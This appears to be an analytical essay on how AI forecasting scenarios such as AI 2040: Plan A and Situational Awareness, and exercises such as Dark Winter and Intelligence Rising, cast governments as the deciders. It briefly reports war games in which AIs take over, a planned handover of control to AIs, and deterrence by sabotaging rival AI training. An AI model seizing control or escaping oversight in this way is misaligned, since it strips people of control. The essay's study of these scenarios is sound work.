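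Plan A would slow AI down for safety, but it aims to finish the work within a decade or two because the treaty may not last longer than that. Alexander points out that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before they lapsed, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. A fifty-year slowdown would probably collapse before it finished, and by then the two countries in the treaty would have far more computing power to race with. A writer who puts dates on a slowdown has to ask how long the treaty will last, a question that an essay in favour of going slowly could easily miss.

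Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that chip smuggling could also prevent a deal that both sides want. The Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips in China are, so it could be unable to prove that it is hiding nothing. He would either enforce the American export controls that lead to smuggling or repeal them.

The team has also run about 100 war games, some of which start from a US–China agreement to try something like Plan A. Those games go better on average than the ones based on *AI 2027*, but not always. In one, the players limited computing power without finding out how it was used. Researchers made little progress, a new American administration lifted the limits a couple of years later, and the AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this has happened roughly twice. This outcome supports the team's case for making AI research public. It also suggests that American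 politics can end the deal, which in the main story has to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036.

"AI 2040: Plan A" says this kind of testing is rare because people want their own policies to look good, and because testing a rival's policy takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. It acknowledges that predicting a policy's effects in a world close to superhuman AI is like planning for a third world war, but says it is still worth trying, just as armies find it useful to play out a war over Taiwan.

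As the team used it, the method starts after the government has adopted the policy, and the rule about good choices assumes that America has done everything required before then. A deal that no Senate would ratify could therefore pass the test easily. The team can find flaws in the agreement this way, but it is much less likely to learn why Americans would never make it.

The commenter who quoted the campaign line raised a version of this problem, arguing that politicians don't naturally connect AI with China and that candidates competing to sound tough on unpopular AI companies would soon propose that the government take the companies over. American law offers ways to do this, and the commenter was surprised that the authors hadn't considered it.

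The team partly agrees that this is a weak area. *Additional research for Plan A*, posted the day after the launch, says the scenario covered American governance only briefly, and that the team was "especially uncertain" about it because the question is social and political and further outside the team's expertise. That is one explanation for the thin domestic cast that doesn't depend on who the readers are. The team also says on its website that it drew on conversations with experts at AI companies, policymakers and national security specialists, who would know more about treaties and data centres than about primaries.

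### The galaxies

With Plan A there is a clear example of the team changing its text to suit the people it hoped would read it.

After superintelligence arrives, the AIs and human governments plan how humanity should spread into space. The team worked out details such as what type of auction should allocate galaxies. Alexander writes that the team took this part out of the main text because it worried that "fancy Washington policymakers" would "get weirded out". The team moved the material to an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. Both are public, but an official who reads only the main story won't see the auction.

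The reason Alexander gives is close to what Collier calls a smoking gun that intended readers shaped the text. Alexander is not one of the six authors this time, and he says his post gives only his own opinions. But he wrote some of the scenario and knows the team well, and it is hard to see why he would invent such an unflattering reason.

The edit is much weaker evidence about the choice of characters. The main story did lose the galaxy auction's bidders and designer, but their choices come too late to affect whether the plan works. By then, the President has made the offer, China has accepted it and the AIs control the missiles. The edit shows that the team imagined officials reading the main text and was willing to rearrange it for them. That makes it easier to believe that the team also chose the deciders with officials in mind, but it isn't evidence that it did.

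Other changes affected the tone. Someone warned Alexander not to call the dividend "UBI" (universal basic income). He had called the plan's middle course between too fast and too slow the "Golden Path", but colleagues he describes as more dignified removed the phrase. They also left him off the list of authors, partly so that he could write what he liked about the plan without bringing it as much bad publicity.

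The team would do only so much to keep officials comfortable. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the ending still "really freaked out" a lot of people. Part of him wished the team had left such things out, but part of him thought people were right to be alarmed and needed to think about the far future.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says that one of the most common objections from readers was that tracking chips would lead to an Orwellian state. He recalls a story, whose source he couldn't find, about a Washington insider who kept proposing regulation that seemed obvious, only to hear from Silicon Valley that enforcing it would take a world dictatorship. If the story is typical, the chip rules that frighten technologists seem ordinary in Washington. The team kept the chip rules in the main text but moved the material about galaxies elsewhere.

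### Who it is for

Soon after the launch, Tremlett (2026) opened a discussion titled *AI 2040* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing good effectively. The first commenter had always struggled to understand who such scenarios were for. The commenter wrote that politicians don't know or care about acausal trade (a theory of how parties that can't communicate might still cooperate), and that much of the text would seem too strange to someone who spends the day on ordinary politics. The commenter suggested that the scenario might be for people who would then persuade the politicians.

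A reply guessed that politicians' staff read *AI 2040: Plan A*. It said the scenario also raises its authors' standing and makes people in government more likely to ask for their advice. Senator Sanders, for example, might never have interviewed Kokotajlo if Kokotajlo hadn't written *AI 2027*. The reply added that politicians may soon want a comprehensive plan for AI, and that the name "Plan A" suits one.

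These are two different accounts of how Plan A could influence governments. If staff read the scenario and pass on its ideas, the story has to persuade them, and it makes sense to worry about galaxies. If it works by raising the authors' standing, officials only need to hear that the authors are serious and have a plan, so it would hardly matter who decides in the story. The reply was a guess, and its author named no staffer who had read Plan A.

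The team clearly hoped to reach officials. It gave the story first to Axios, a news site with many readers in Washington. Kokotajlo told the Axios reporter that recommending the right thing is still good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". When a reader asked whether the team meant to persuade President Trump or wait for the next President, the team member who wrote the post on further research favoured pitching to both administrations.

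Alexander suggests that ordinary readers can use Plan A too. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, Alexander wants them to ask whether the politician has any idea where AI development will end, and whether that idea is as good as Plan A. If it isn't, he thinks they should consider demanding something better. He also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plan ready then shapes the future.

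At least one reader tried to act on the plan as a citizen, asking in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* whether there was a bill to show local representatives with the words "please support this". Kokotajlo has listed smaller measures that would help, such as whistleblower protection and better chip tracking, but the list is not a bill that a constituent can ask a representative to vote for. The scenario gives much more guidance to a president than to a constituent.

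### Wanted, or merely feasible

The researcher Richard Ngo had worked part-time as a consultant to the AI Futures Project for a year, mostly criticising drafts of Plan A. The team fixed some of the problems he raised, then paid him to write up the rest to publish at the launch. It didn't review his essay beforehand, and Ngo warned readers not to treat it as fully unbiased. The money may have made him gentler, but his objections concern the plan's basic design.

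Ngo objects that readers can't tell whether Plan A describes what its authors want or only what they think is possible. He calls it an optimistic forecast, which leaves out anything its authors consider unlikely or bad. His main example is the handover of control to AIs in 2040. It might be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the best one they think feasible, or just the one they could most easily persuade people to accept. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover, because most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change in the time the story allows. He also worries that if even safety campaigners seem to want a handover by 2040, slower plans will look politically extreme. He had advised the team to remove every date after the deal.

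According to the round-up, many readers had the same difficulty, and the authors would also prefer a slower handover. Larsen answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates what the team hopes for from what it considers realistic. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he felt "a bit bad" about the confusion. He said the team had noticed the problem before the launch and could have been clearer, perhaps by delaying. He suggested that readers treat the key recommendations as recommendations and everything else as a prediction of what would follow from them.

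The rule works well for some of the decision-makers. The President's offer is a recommendation, and China's acceptance is a prediction. The dividend is partly a recommendation and partly a prediction. The authors favour it, but they wouldn't choose to give foreigners less than Americans, as happens in the story. They included that because they thought it was what Americans would do.

The rule works badly for the ending. Alexander says that in the story the AIs begin building superintelligence soon after the 2040 handover "just for narrative flow", and that people should give them until 2100 if they need that long to be safe. By his account, the date in the title is not quite a recommendation or a prediction. This supports Ngo's complaint better than any of Ngo's own examples.

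### A deal made from the top

Ngo also argues that Plan A underrates domestic politics because it treats a race between the United States and China as the default. He expects both governments to worry more about what AI does at home. Republicans and Democrats will each fear its power in the other's hands, and China's leaders will fear losing control of their own population. These fears could make both countries cautious without a treaty. A treaty may still be necessary, but he thinks it would be sturdier if it built on laws the two countries already had. A deal that starts with national leaders could also help them gather power at home. In one of the team's war games, the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

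In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the authors count Ngo among their constructive critics and accuse Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, of seriously misrepresenting the proposal. But they disagreed somewhat about how to answer Ngo on this point. According to the round-up, Larsen replied that people already think and talk in terms of a race, especially in Washington, and that the scenario has to acknowledge this. Kokotajlo largely accepted the criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that the plan was "too DC-brained". It assumed that America can't regulate AI until other countries do, when a large part of the American public already wants strict regulation whatever China does.

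Larsen's reply is better evidence than the galaxies of why the story has the decision-makers it does. The race makes a deal with China necessary, and that deal makes the President a central figure. If the team kept the race because Washington readers expect one, those readers did influence who decides in the story. But Larsen may have meant only that officials who think in terms of a race will act accordingly, which would be a forecast. Kokotajlo's phrase is similarly ambiguous, because a writer can become DC-brained by writing for Washington or by spending a lot of time talking to people there. The round-up also reports Larsen's view second-hand and in a single clause, so it is weak evidence.

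Plan A mentions an alternative in an aside labelled "Domestic-first Plan A", in which the United States would regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. Ngo considered an aside far too little, and Kokotajlo now wishes the team had made this version the main story. He changed his mind mostly because of feedback, and now considers this order more plausible and better strategy. He thinks China would take the offer more seriously from a country that had already made some sacrifices. The United States would also gain time if AI moved faster than expected, and his own median date for full automation of AI research is 2028, a year before the deal in the story.

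He sketched the domestic version for 80,000 Hours, stressing that the team hadn't worked it out. AI companies now use perhaps half their computing power for research and training. The government could require them to use 80 per cent for serving customers and 20 per cent for research, which would slow progress by perhaps a quarter or a half. He thinks officials could enforce this fairly easily, and that China would catch up only a little because so much Chinese progress depends on copying American work. He would also give the government explicit power to stop dangerous research, with something like the Supreme Court or a congressional committee overseeing the President's decisions.

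In this version, Congress would probably have to pass the law, judges or legislators could overrule the President, and public demand for regulation would help start the process. China's leaders would still matter, but they would enter the story later. The same team could write this version for the same officials in Washington.

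## Situational Awareness and Superintelligence Strategy: the race as told to national security officials

Larsen defended the race in Plan A by saying that people in Washington already think in those terms. Two texts had addressed them that way before his team published either of its scenarios. Both draw on nuclear history, but they give nearly opposite advice. *Situational Awareness*, published by a former OpenAI researcher in June 2024, predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence and argued that it had to do so before China. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by three authors including a former chief executive of Google, warned that an open attempt to build it first would provoke rivals into sabotage.

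### A few hundred people, and the reader

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company regarded this as a leak. Two months later he published a 165-page series of essays.

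Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, predicts that AIs will outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and that superintelligence will arrive by the end of the decade. In between, the mood in Washington turns sombre, and by 2027 or 2028 the government has its own AGI programme, which he calls The Project. He considers this the single most likely course of events, though he admits he is almost certainly wrong about important parts. He spends most of the text arguing for these steps rather than narrating them, but he includes enough dates and actors for it to count as a scenario.

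He never says outright who the essays are for. He asks readers who think San Francisco's AI researchers are "totally crazy" to suppose that the researchers are right, which sounds like an appeal to officials and other outsiders. But he is clearly addressing the researchers when he ends the chapter *The Project* with "See you in the desert, friends", an allusion to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the atomic bomb.

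In the introduction to *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understand what is coming. He suggests they may go down in history like Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, three physicists who helped create nuclear weapons. By the last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, the group includes the reader. He writes that no crack team is coming, that the handful of people holding everything together are "you and your buddies and their buddies", and that the fate of the world rests on them for the next few years.

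Membership in this group depends on understanding what Aschenbrenner says is about to happen, not on rank or a security clearance. He spends 165 pages explaining it, so a reader who finishes and agrees with him more or less becomes a member, which is flattering. Officials who doubt him look ignorant, because the paper leaves them with the pundits who see only hype.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

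Aschenbrenner's main comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. An official who reads his history of it learns that delay is the mistake to avoid. In his account, Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, but officials wasted his warning. Szilard drafted the letter that Einstein sent to the President in 1939, but the resulting committee achieved little, and Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full effort began only in December.

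In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what is at stake. The American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. "The United States must win", he writes. He wants the government to protect AI companies' secrets from Chinese spies, get the largest data centres built in America, and have the companies work with the military and intelligence agencies.

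In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He expects that by the time both governments believe in AGI strongly enough to worry about safety, they will also believe that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by secretly building more, whereas one secret crash programme in AI might win everything. He wants the United States instead to build a lead of about two years, spend part of it on safety, and offer China a deal once an American victory is certain.

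American officials are central to the story, but they can't decide whether to have a Project, because Aschenbrenner considers it inevitable. They decide only when to start, which allies to bring in and how competently to run it. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and the *AI 2027* team likewise denies recommending anything. But he also writes, "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better." He wants officials to make his forecast come true sooner, whereas the *AI 2027* team hoped its own would fail.

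### Deterrence instead of a project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against such a programme. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

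*Superintelligence Strategy* takes its model from the Cold War. A country that builds superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every other country, or keep control and dominate them. Either way, rivals have a reason to stop the attempt, first by secretly corrupting the AI's training and, if that fails, by physically attacking data centres. Since each country knows this, none dares to make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which either nuclear superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

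Superintelligence Strategy argues against an American crash programme because rivals could easily find and target its data centres. It adds that many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. The paper asks governments to tell each other in advance how they would retaliate, to put data centres far from cities and to let rivals see some of what happens inside. It also recommends that states track advanced chips as they track nuclear material, so that terrorists can't get them, and make more chips at home.

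The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation* is clearly aimed at policymakers. Varun Krovi, who runs the fund, calls the paper "a call to action" and says policymakers must put the strategy into effect. The paper's authors are more guarded. In a Q&A, they deny advocating attacks and present MAIM as a description of the incentives that states face. An editor of the forum where Hendrycks announced the paper praised its candour but felt that, like Aschenbrenner's essays, it presented what its authors wanted as inevitable while also arguing that it was a good idea.

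*Against racing to AGI (2025)* treats deterrence as more promising than a race, because two countries that fear sabotage would both slow down. But if AI projects became hard to hack, the threat of sabotage would depend on missiles alone, and a small misjudgement could start a war.

| Actor | In Aschenbrenner | In Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Decider on when and how to run The Project, but not on whether to have one | Decider: can bid for dominance, hold back or sabotage a rival |
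| China's government | Reacts: steals secrets, races, takes a deal after losing | Decider, with the same options |
| AI companies | React: merge more or less "voluntarily" | React: tighten security when governments give them a reason |
| AI researchers | Borderline: matter most until the government steps in | React: some pose a security problem |

The prominence of governments fits the idea that writers put their readers at the centre, but it fits equally well with a sincere belief that superintelligence is a weapon, which all four authors seem to hold. The difference in China's role is more informative, because it suggests that writing for American officials doesn't require making their rival passive. Superintelligence Strategy was written mainly for Americans, yet it gives China as much power to choose as the United States, since deterrence makes no sense unless the other side can choose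 too.

### Who took it up

*America's Superintelligence Project (2025)*, a report on how the United States might run such a programme safely, links in its notes to the Commission's recommendations, to *Situational Awareness* and to a post in which Ivanka Trump, the President's daughter, recommended Aschenbrenner's essays. These links show that people close to power read and shared the essays, but not that anyone in government changed a decision because of them. Aschenbrenner made the comparison to the Manhattan Project five months before the Commission called for one, but it is obvious enough that the Commission could have thought of it independently, so the timing is only weak evidence of influence.

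Military writers use similar language. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, calls for a philosophy of war to help the "Free World" win the race to AGI. In June 2026, a writer for Small Wars Journal predicted that the winner of the AI race would be able to shape the world order. "Free World" was a Cold War slogan long before Aschenbrenner used it in a chapter title, so the phrase alone doesn't prove that anyone borrowed it from him.

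Hendrycks himself presented his paper to security specialists in March 2025 on the podcast of Lawfare, which covers law and national security (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). The appearance suggests how the authors hoped to have influence, but it doesn't show whether they had any.

The essays most clearly found support among investors. Alongside them, Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness. The fund's size is over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University. mythos.one, a personal website and a weaker source, describes growth from roughly $225 million to about $5.5 billion. Axios' summary of the essays, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), was written the month they came out and included a "reality check" noting that he was an AI investor.

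In the last chapter he openly mentions that betting heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023 had "been great". His investments can count for or against him, since someone who puts money on a forecast probably believes it but also profits if others come to believe it and buy the same shares.

### How a story could start a race

Suppose an American official is considering a rule that would make companies test each new AI for six months before release. At first, the official sees the rule's drawback as a six-month delay to a useful product. Then the official reads that China is racing, and that whoever falls a few months behind may stay behind forever. The rule now seems naive, so the official drops it and supports more money for data centres. Chinese officials notice, those who had argued for caution lose the argument, and China speeds up. When American intelligence agencies report this,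 the official concludes that the warning was right, although it may have been false when the official read it.

*Against Aschenbrenner* makes the most detailed version of this argument, starting from securitisation theory in international relations. According to the theory, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees, which then justifies measures that would normally be unacceptable. Physical danger alone doesn't make something a security matter. Nobody expects a country to bomb a coal plant just across the border that kills ten of its people a year, but if a missile from the same place kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility.

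The critic then cites Nathan Sears, a researcher who studied ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. According to Sears, great powers failed to deal with such threats when they put their own nation's survival ahead of humanity's. The critic thinks Aschenbrenner encourages this, and counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". The critic argues that once governments believe their survival depends on being first, they will race even if they have no real competitor.

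The word counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasised but not what readers did. Sears's cases are better evidence, though the causation may run the other way. Perhaps governments treat a technology as a matter of national security because it could win them a war, and cooperate more easily over ozone because aerosol sprays offer no military advantage. Biological weapons are a partial counterexample, since Sears counts the effort to control them as at least a partial success despite their military uses.

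Aschenbrenner's argument about treaties also works as a reply to the charge that his essays encourage a race. If a short lead is decisive and cheating on a treaty is easy, the United States and China will race whatever anyone writes. He expects advances in AI to alert both governments, and on that view his essays only give Americans some advance warning.

Ngo, who also criticised Plan A for taking the race as given, thinks this style of reasoning has failed before. He compares it to that of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. One commenter wanted better evidence that von Neumann held this view, but granted that his wife and daughter both believed he did. According to Ngo, von Neumann reasoned from an abstract game in which the superpowers could not coexist, and his arguing this way made coexistence less likely. Many practical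 obstacles kept the superpowers from the war his logic predicted. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Bertrand Russell's arguments for preventive war.

The comparison is good evidence that a brilliant person can mistake a simple model for a forecast. Because the nuclear attack never came, it gives little support to the idea that such forecasts help cause what they predict. That danger may still be greater with AI, because a race can develop through many small decisions about money and rules, whereas a president would have had to order the attack.

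### Who gains from the story

AI companies can use the idea of a race with China to present requests for fewer rules or more money as patriotic. Some of their leaders use similar language. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that powerful AI could give the United States and its allies "robust military superiority". He may well believe this, but his company would also help supply the AI.

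When Sun raised the problem of self-fulfilling prophecies in *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo said it kept him up at night "a bit". He feared that companies would put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors and cite it as a reason to cut corners on safety, saying "But China!" or pointing to a more reckless competitor. But he argued that they would be rationalising what they wanted to do anyway, and would find another excuse if his scenario didn't exist. He also argued that the public needs to know where AI is heading. In his bus comparison, it would be silly to keep quiet about the cliff in case the driver sped up.

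The first defence is fairly convincing for companies, which had reasons to go fast long before anyone wrote these scenarios. It is less convincing for officials, because not all of them have a product to sell, and some may get much of their picture of AI from texts like these. The bus comparison also leaves out a second warning. In a race story, the driver hears about the cliff but also about another bus drawing level, which is a reason to accelerate. Vance's answer to Douthat, that China might not pause if America did, suggests that he had at least heard the second warning.

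### Cause or report

Knowing what the rival was doing when a warning appeared helps show whether the story caused a race or only described one. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent. The scientists who pressed for it sincerely feared a German bomb, and the fear was reasonable at the time, but Germany never came close to building one. The race that followed was with the Soviet Union, which responded to the American bomb by making its own.

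For AI, the best evidence would come from documents. An American memo that dropped a safety rule and cited *Situational Awareness* as the reason would support the first half of the chain. A Chinese plan that cited American talk of a Manhattan Project would support the second half. If Chinese leaders had instead ordered an all-out effort before any of these texts appeared, or without knowing of them, the texts would have described that effort without causing it. Comparing officials who read the essays with similar officials who didn't would also help.

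The rivalry between the United States and China predates the texts. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022. Aschenbrenner praises those restrictions. At most, the texts could have strengthened the rivalry or turned it towards superintelligence in particular.

Since 2025 American officials have talked as the argument predicts. *Beyond human control (2025)* reports that current and former White House insiders said they feared losing the lead to China more than they feared the technology, and concludes that this belief shaped policy more than any other. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said in February 2025 that China would win if America hobbled itself with "unnecessary regulations", which is the step in the argument where restraint begins to look naive. But Sacks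 was a technology investor who might have opposed the regulations anyway, and he said this before *Superintelligence Strategy* or *AI 2027* came out.

The government's actions fit the story less well. In July 2025 the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", yet that December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to China. His administration would hardly have allowed this if it thought a few months' lead would decide the century. By December 2026 the leading American AI companies had not merged into a government project either, although Aschenbrenner's forecast allows until 2028 for one. Officials seem to have accepted the parts of the race story that supported fewer rules more readily than the parts that would have reduced American companies' sales or independence. Kokotajlo expected companies to use his scenario in much the same way.

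## Dark Winter and Intelligence Rising: exercises that give officials the deciding roles

A tabletop exercise is a role-playing session in which participants play governments, companies or officials in a crisis. An official who reads about a race with China can only imagine being in the room when the President chooses, whereas an exercise lets the official act out that scene. Some organisers use these exercises to persuade officials, and the team behind *AI 2027* also used them to collect ideas for its story.

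### How an exercise runs

The organisers choose the roles, such as President, Secretary of State or head of an AI company, then assign each to a player or a small team and brief them on the situation. In each turn, which may stand for a week or for two years, the players talk, bargain and choose what to do. A referee then decides what follows, sometimes by rolling dice, and briefs everyone again. After the last turn, the group discusses what happened and what it would do differently.

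Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, place tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, players answer questions about a prompt, but their answers don't change the story. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. A tabletop exercise suits busy officials because it can fit into an afternoon and still show players the consequences of their choices.

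The seats in an exercise determine who can make decisions. If someone turned the invented Northlight story into an exercise, it might have seats for the President, Northlight's chief executive and China's government. The referee could still include the marchers by announcing that crowds had filled the streets, but no player would choose whether to march, what to demand or when to go home. If a player then wrote up the exercise as a scenario, the marchers would only react, whatever the writer believed about the power of protest. The writer could let other people make decisions later, but would have to invent their choices without help from the game.

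### Dark Winter

In Dark Winter, held on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, prominent Americans played a National Security Council facing a smallpox attack. According to Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, supporters of biodefence developed the exercise as part of an effort to convince officials that such an attack was a serious threat, although none had ever happened. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) describes a more neutral aim, to examine the challenges that senior policymakers would face. The organisers could have had both aims, but Lakoff's account makes Dark Winter a clearer case of persuasion than *AI 2027*, whose writers deny recommending anything.

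The former senator Sam Nunn played the President. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself, and former directors of the CIA and the FBI played their old roles. The council met three times to respond to events spanning about two weeks.

Barrett (2006) describes the game in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*. At the first meeting, the players learned of about 50 known or suspected cases in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Oklahoma. Keating wanted a promise that all 3.5 million Oklahomans would get the vaccine within 72 hours, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school. But the country had only 12 million doses for 280 million people, or about one for every 23. The council chose ring vaccination, which means isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts. It also decided to tell the public immediately. The briefings had strongly implied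 that Iraq was behind the attack, so the council sent another aircraft carrier group to the Persian Gulf.

By day six there were 2,000 cases in 15 states. The council let each state set its own rules on isolation, while drug companies began making more vaccine and Russia donated four million doses. By day thirteen there were 16,000 cases and at least 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had run out. Advisers told the council to expect another 17,000 cases within 12 days, then ten times as many with each new generation of infections. The exercise ended there, and the players left thinking they had done little to stop a global disaster.

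Keating's presence made a visible difference. *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes him warning that governors "are not going to permit you to make our states leper colonies". Conflict between the states and Washington became one of the exercise's published lessons. A group made up only of federal officials might have mentioned the governors, but its members would not have had a governor's reasons to refuse federal demands.

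Barrett thinks the design left out a more important lesson. The designers had drawn partly on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, in which one traveller who never fell ill set off 174 infections. Kosovo had 5 per cent of the country's people and 71 per cent of the cases. Its Albanian majority had long faced discrimination, its clinics were fewer and worse than elsewhere in the country, and as many as 30 per cent of its people were unvaccinated. The Dark Winter players weren't told any of this, though Barrett concedes that a real National Security Council wouldn't normally be told either, since its members expect to discuss threats and responses. Such a council can send ships and ration vaccine within a day, but it can't build clinics in two weeks. Casting the players as council members therefore helped to make smallpox look like a problem of vaccine supply and foreign enemies.

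### Ten infections per case

The disease spread as it did because the designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. They also assumed that the attack would infect 3,000 people at first and that 30 per cent of patients would die. The table shows how much depends on the rate of spread if nothing slows the disease down.

| New infections per case | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
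|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

If each case infects ten people, the fourth generation alone has three million cases and about 900,000 deaths. This is close to the worst outcome Scientific American reported for Dark Winter, three million infected and a million dead. If each case infects only two, the fourth generation has less than 1 per cent as many cases.

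Critics preferred the lower numbers. An article for Fox News quoted researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who concluded that an average above two people infected by each case "cannot be demonstrated reliably". *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a later review of 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, found that each case at the start of an outbreak infected a median of two people, with a range from none to 38. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treats two to five as plausible for smallpox in the past.

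These figures don't prove that ten was wrong, because many people in the post-war outbreaks had been vaccinated, whereas most Americans in 2001 had little or no protection. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* cites an earlier estimate of 4.5 to 10.1 for a population with no immunity. But Dark Winter's designers assumed that 20 per cent of Americans were still immune, so their ten corresponds to about 12.5 in a population with no immunity, which is above that range. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page now describes the inputs as fictional and the exercise as a training resource.

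The assumed rate also affects how much vaccine a country seems to need. In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, one outbreak starts with 100 cases, reaches 4,200 and takes about nine million doses to control. With only two infections per case, the total is 1,548 cases and about 3.3 million doses, even though officials start their response 15 days later. Both dose totals are middle estimates with a wide range around them, but they are below the 12 million doses the Dark Winter council used up.

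Barrett accepts that planners have good reasons to rehearse the worst case. But the players didn't know which assumptions they were playing under, so they couldn't tell how much of their failure came from their own choices and how much from a number the designers had picked beforehand.

### What came of it

Participants later testified to Congress about the exercise. Barrett also reports that they briefed the Vice President and the national security adviser, and that the briefings won support for a national vaccination campaign. His only source for this is SourceWatch, a wiki, so the evidence is weak. Scientific American reports that Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, referred to Dark Winter several times. The government planned to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases, and the magazine says officials based the plan partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models.

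Dark Winter's influence on the plan is hard to judge because the attacks of 11 September came less than three months after the exercise, and the anthrax letters followed within weeks. Any government would then have worried more about biological weapons. The attacks explain the choice of smallpox less well, since anthrax doesn't spread from person to person and a smallpox vaccine doesn't protect against it. Dark Winter had already shown influential people a simulated smallpox attack and vaccine shortage, so it may have affected which danger they thought of first. But specialists had been writing about smallpox as a weapon since at least 1999, and by late 2002 the government was preparing for war with Iraq, which it suspected of having biological weapons. The exercise probably helped to get smallpox onto the agenda, but there is no good evidence that the programme depended on it.

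Only about 40,000 civilians had received the vaccine by the end of 2003, less than half of 1 per cent of the target. The military vaccinated several hundred thousand of its own people separately. The civilian programme was voluntary, and most of the doctors, nurses and emergency workers it was meant for did not take part, many of them worried about side effects. Nobody in Dark Winter had played a nurse, but nurses' choices had a large effect on how widely the policy was carried out. Nunn had come close to predicting this. CIDRAP quotes him as saying that no "federal force out there" could make 300 million people do things they didn't want to do.

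### Intelligence Rising

Dark Winter took place once, so it can't show which results would recur with other players. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build powerful AI, and its designers have run it many times. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began with free-form role-play in 2017 and had a structured game by 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on almost 200 hours of play from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

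Four teams play, usually the American and Chinese governments and two companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, a team divides its research effort among technologies and takes two policy actions, openly or in secret. American presidential elections come every two turns, so a turn covers two years and a government takes about one major action a year. The teams are moving toward "radically transformative AI", which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

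Teams repeatedly stole each other's research. When companies published all their work, they almost always began to race. Companies also urged governments to take safety seriously while often neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and a few games ended in nuclear war. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the developers have become more worried about such attacks. Few games produced a treaty to slow down or to build the AI jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually cheated.

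Near the end of almost every game, the facilitator asked the team with the most advanced AI whether they wanted to delay using it for the sake of safety. No team did, although many players knew a lot about AI safety and some worked in the field. Games tended to go better when players agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had built such an AI. Even then, the facilitator usually rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

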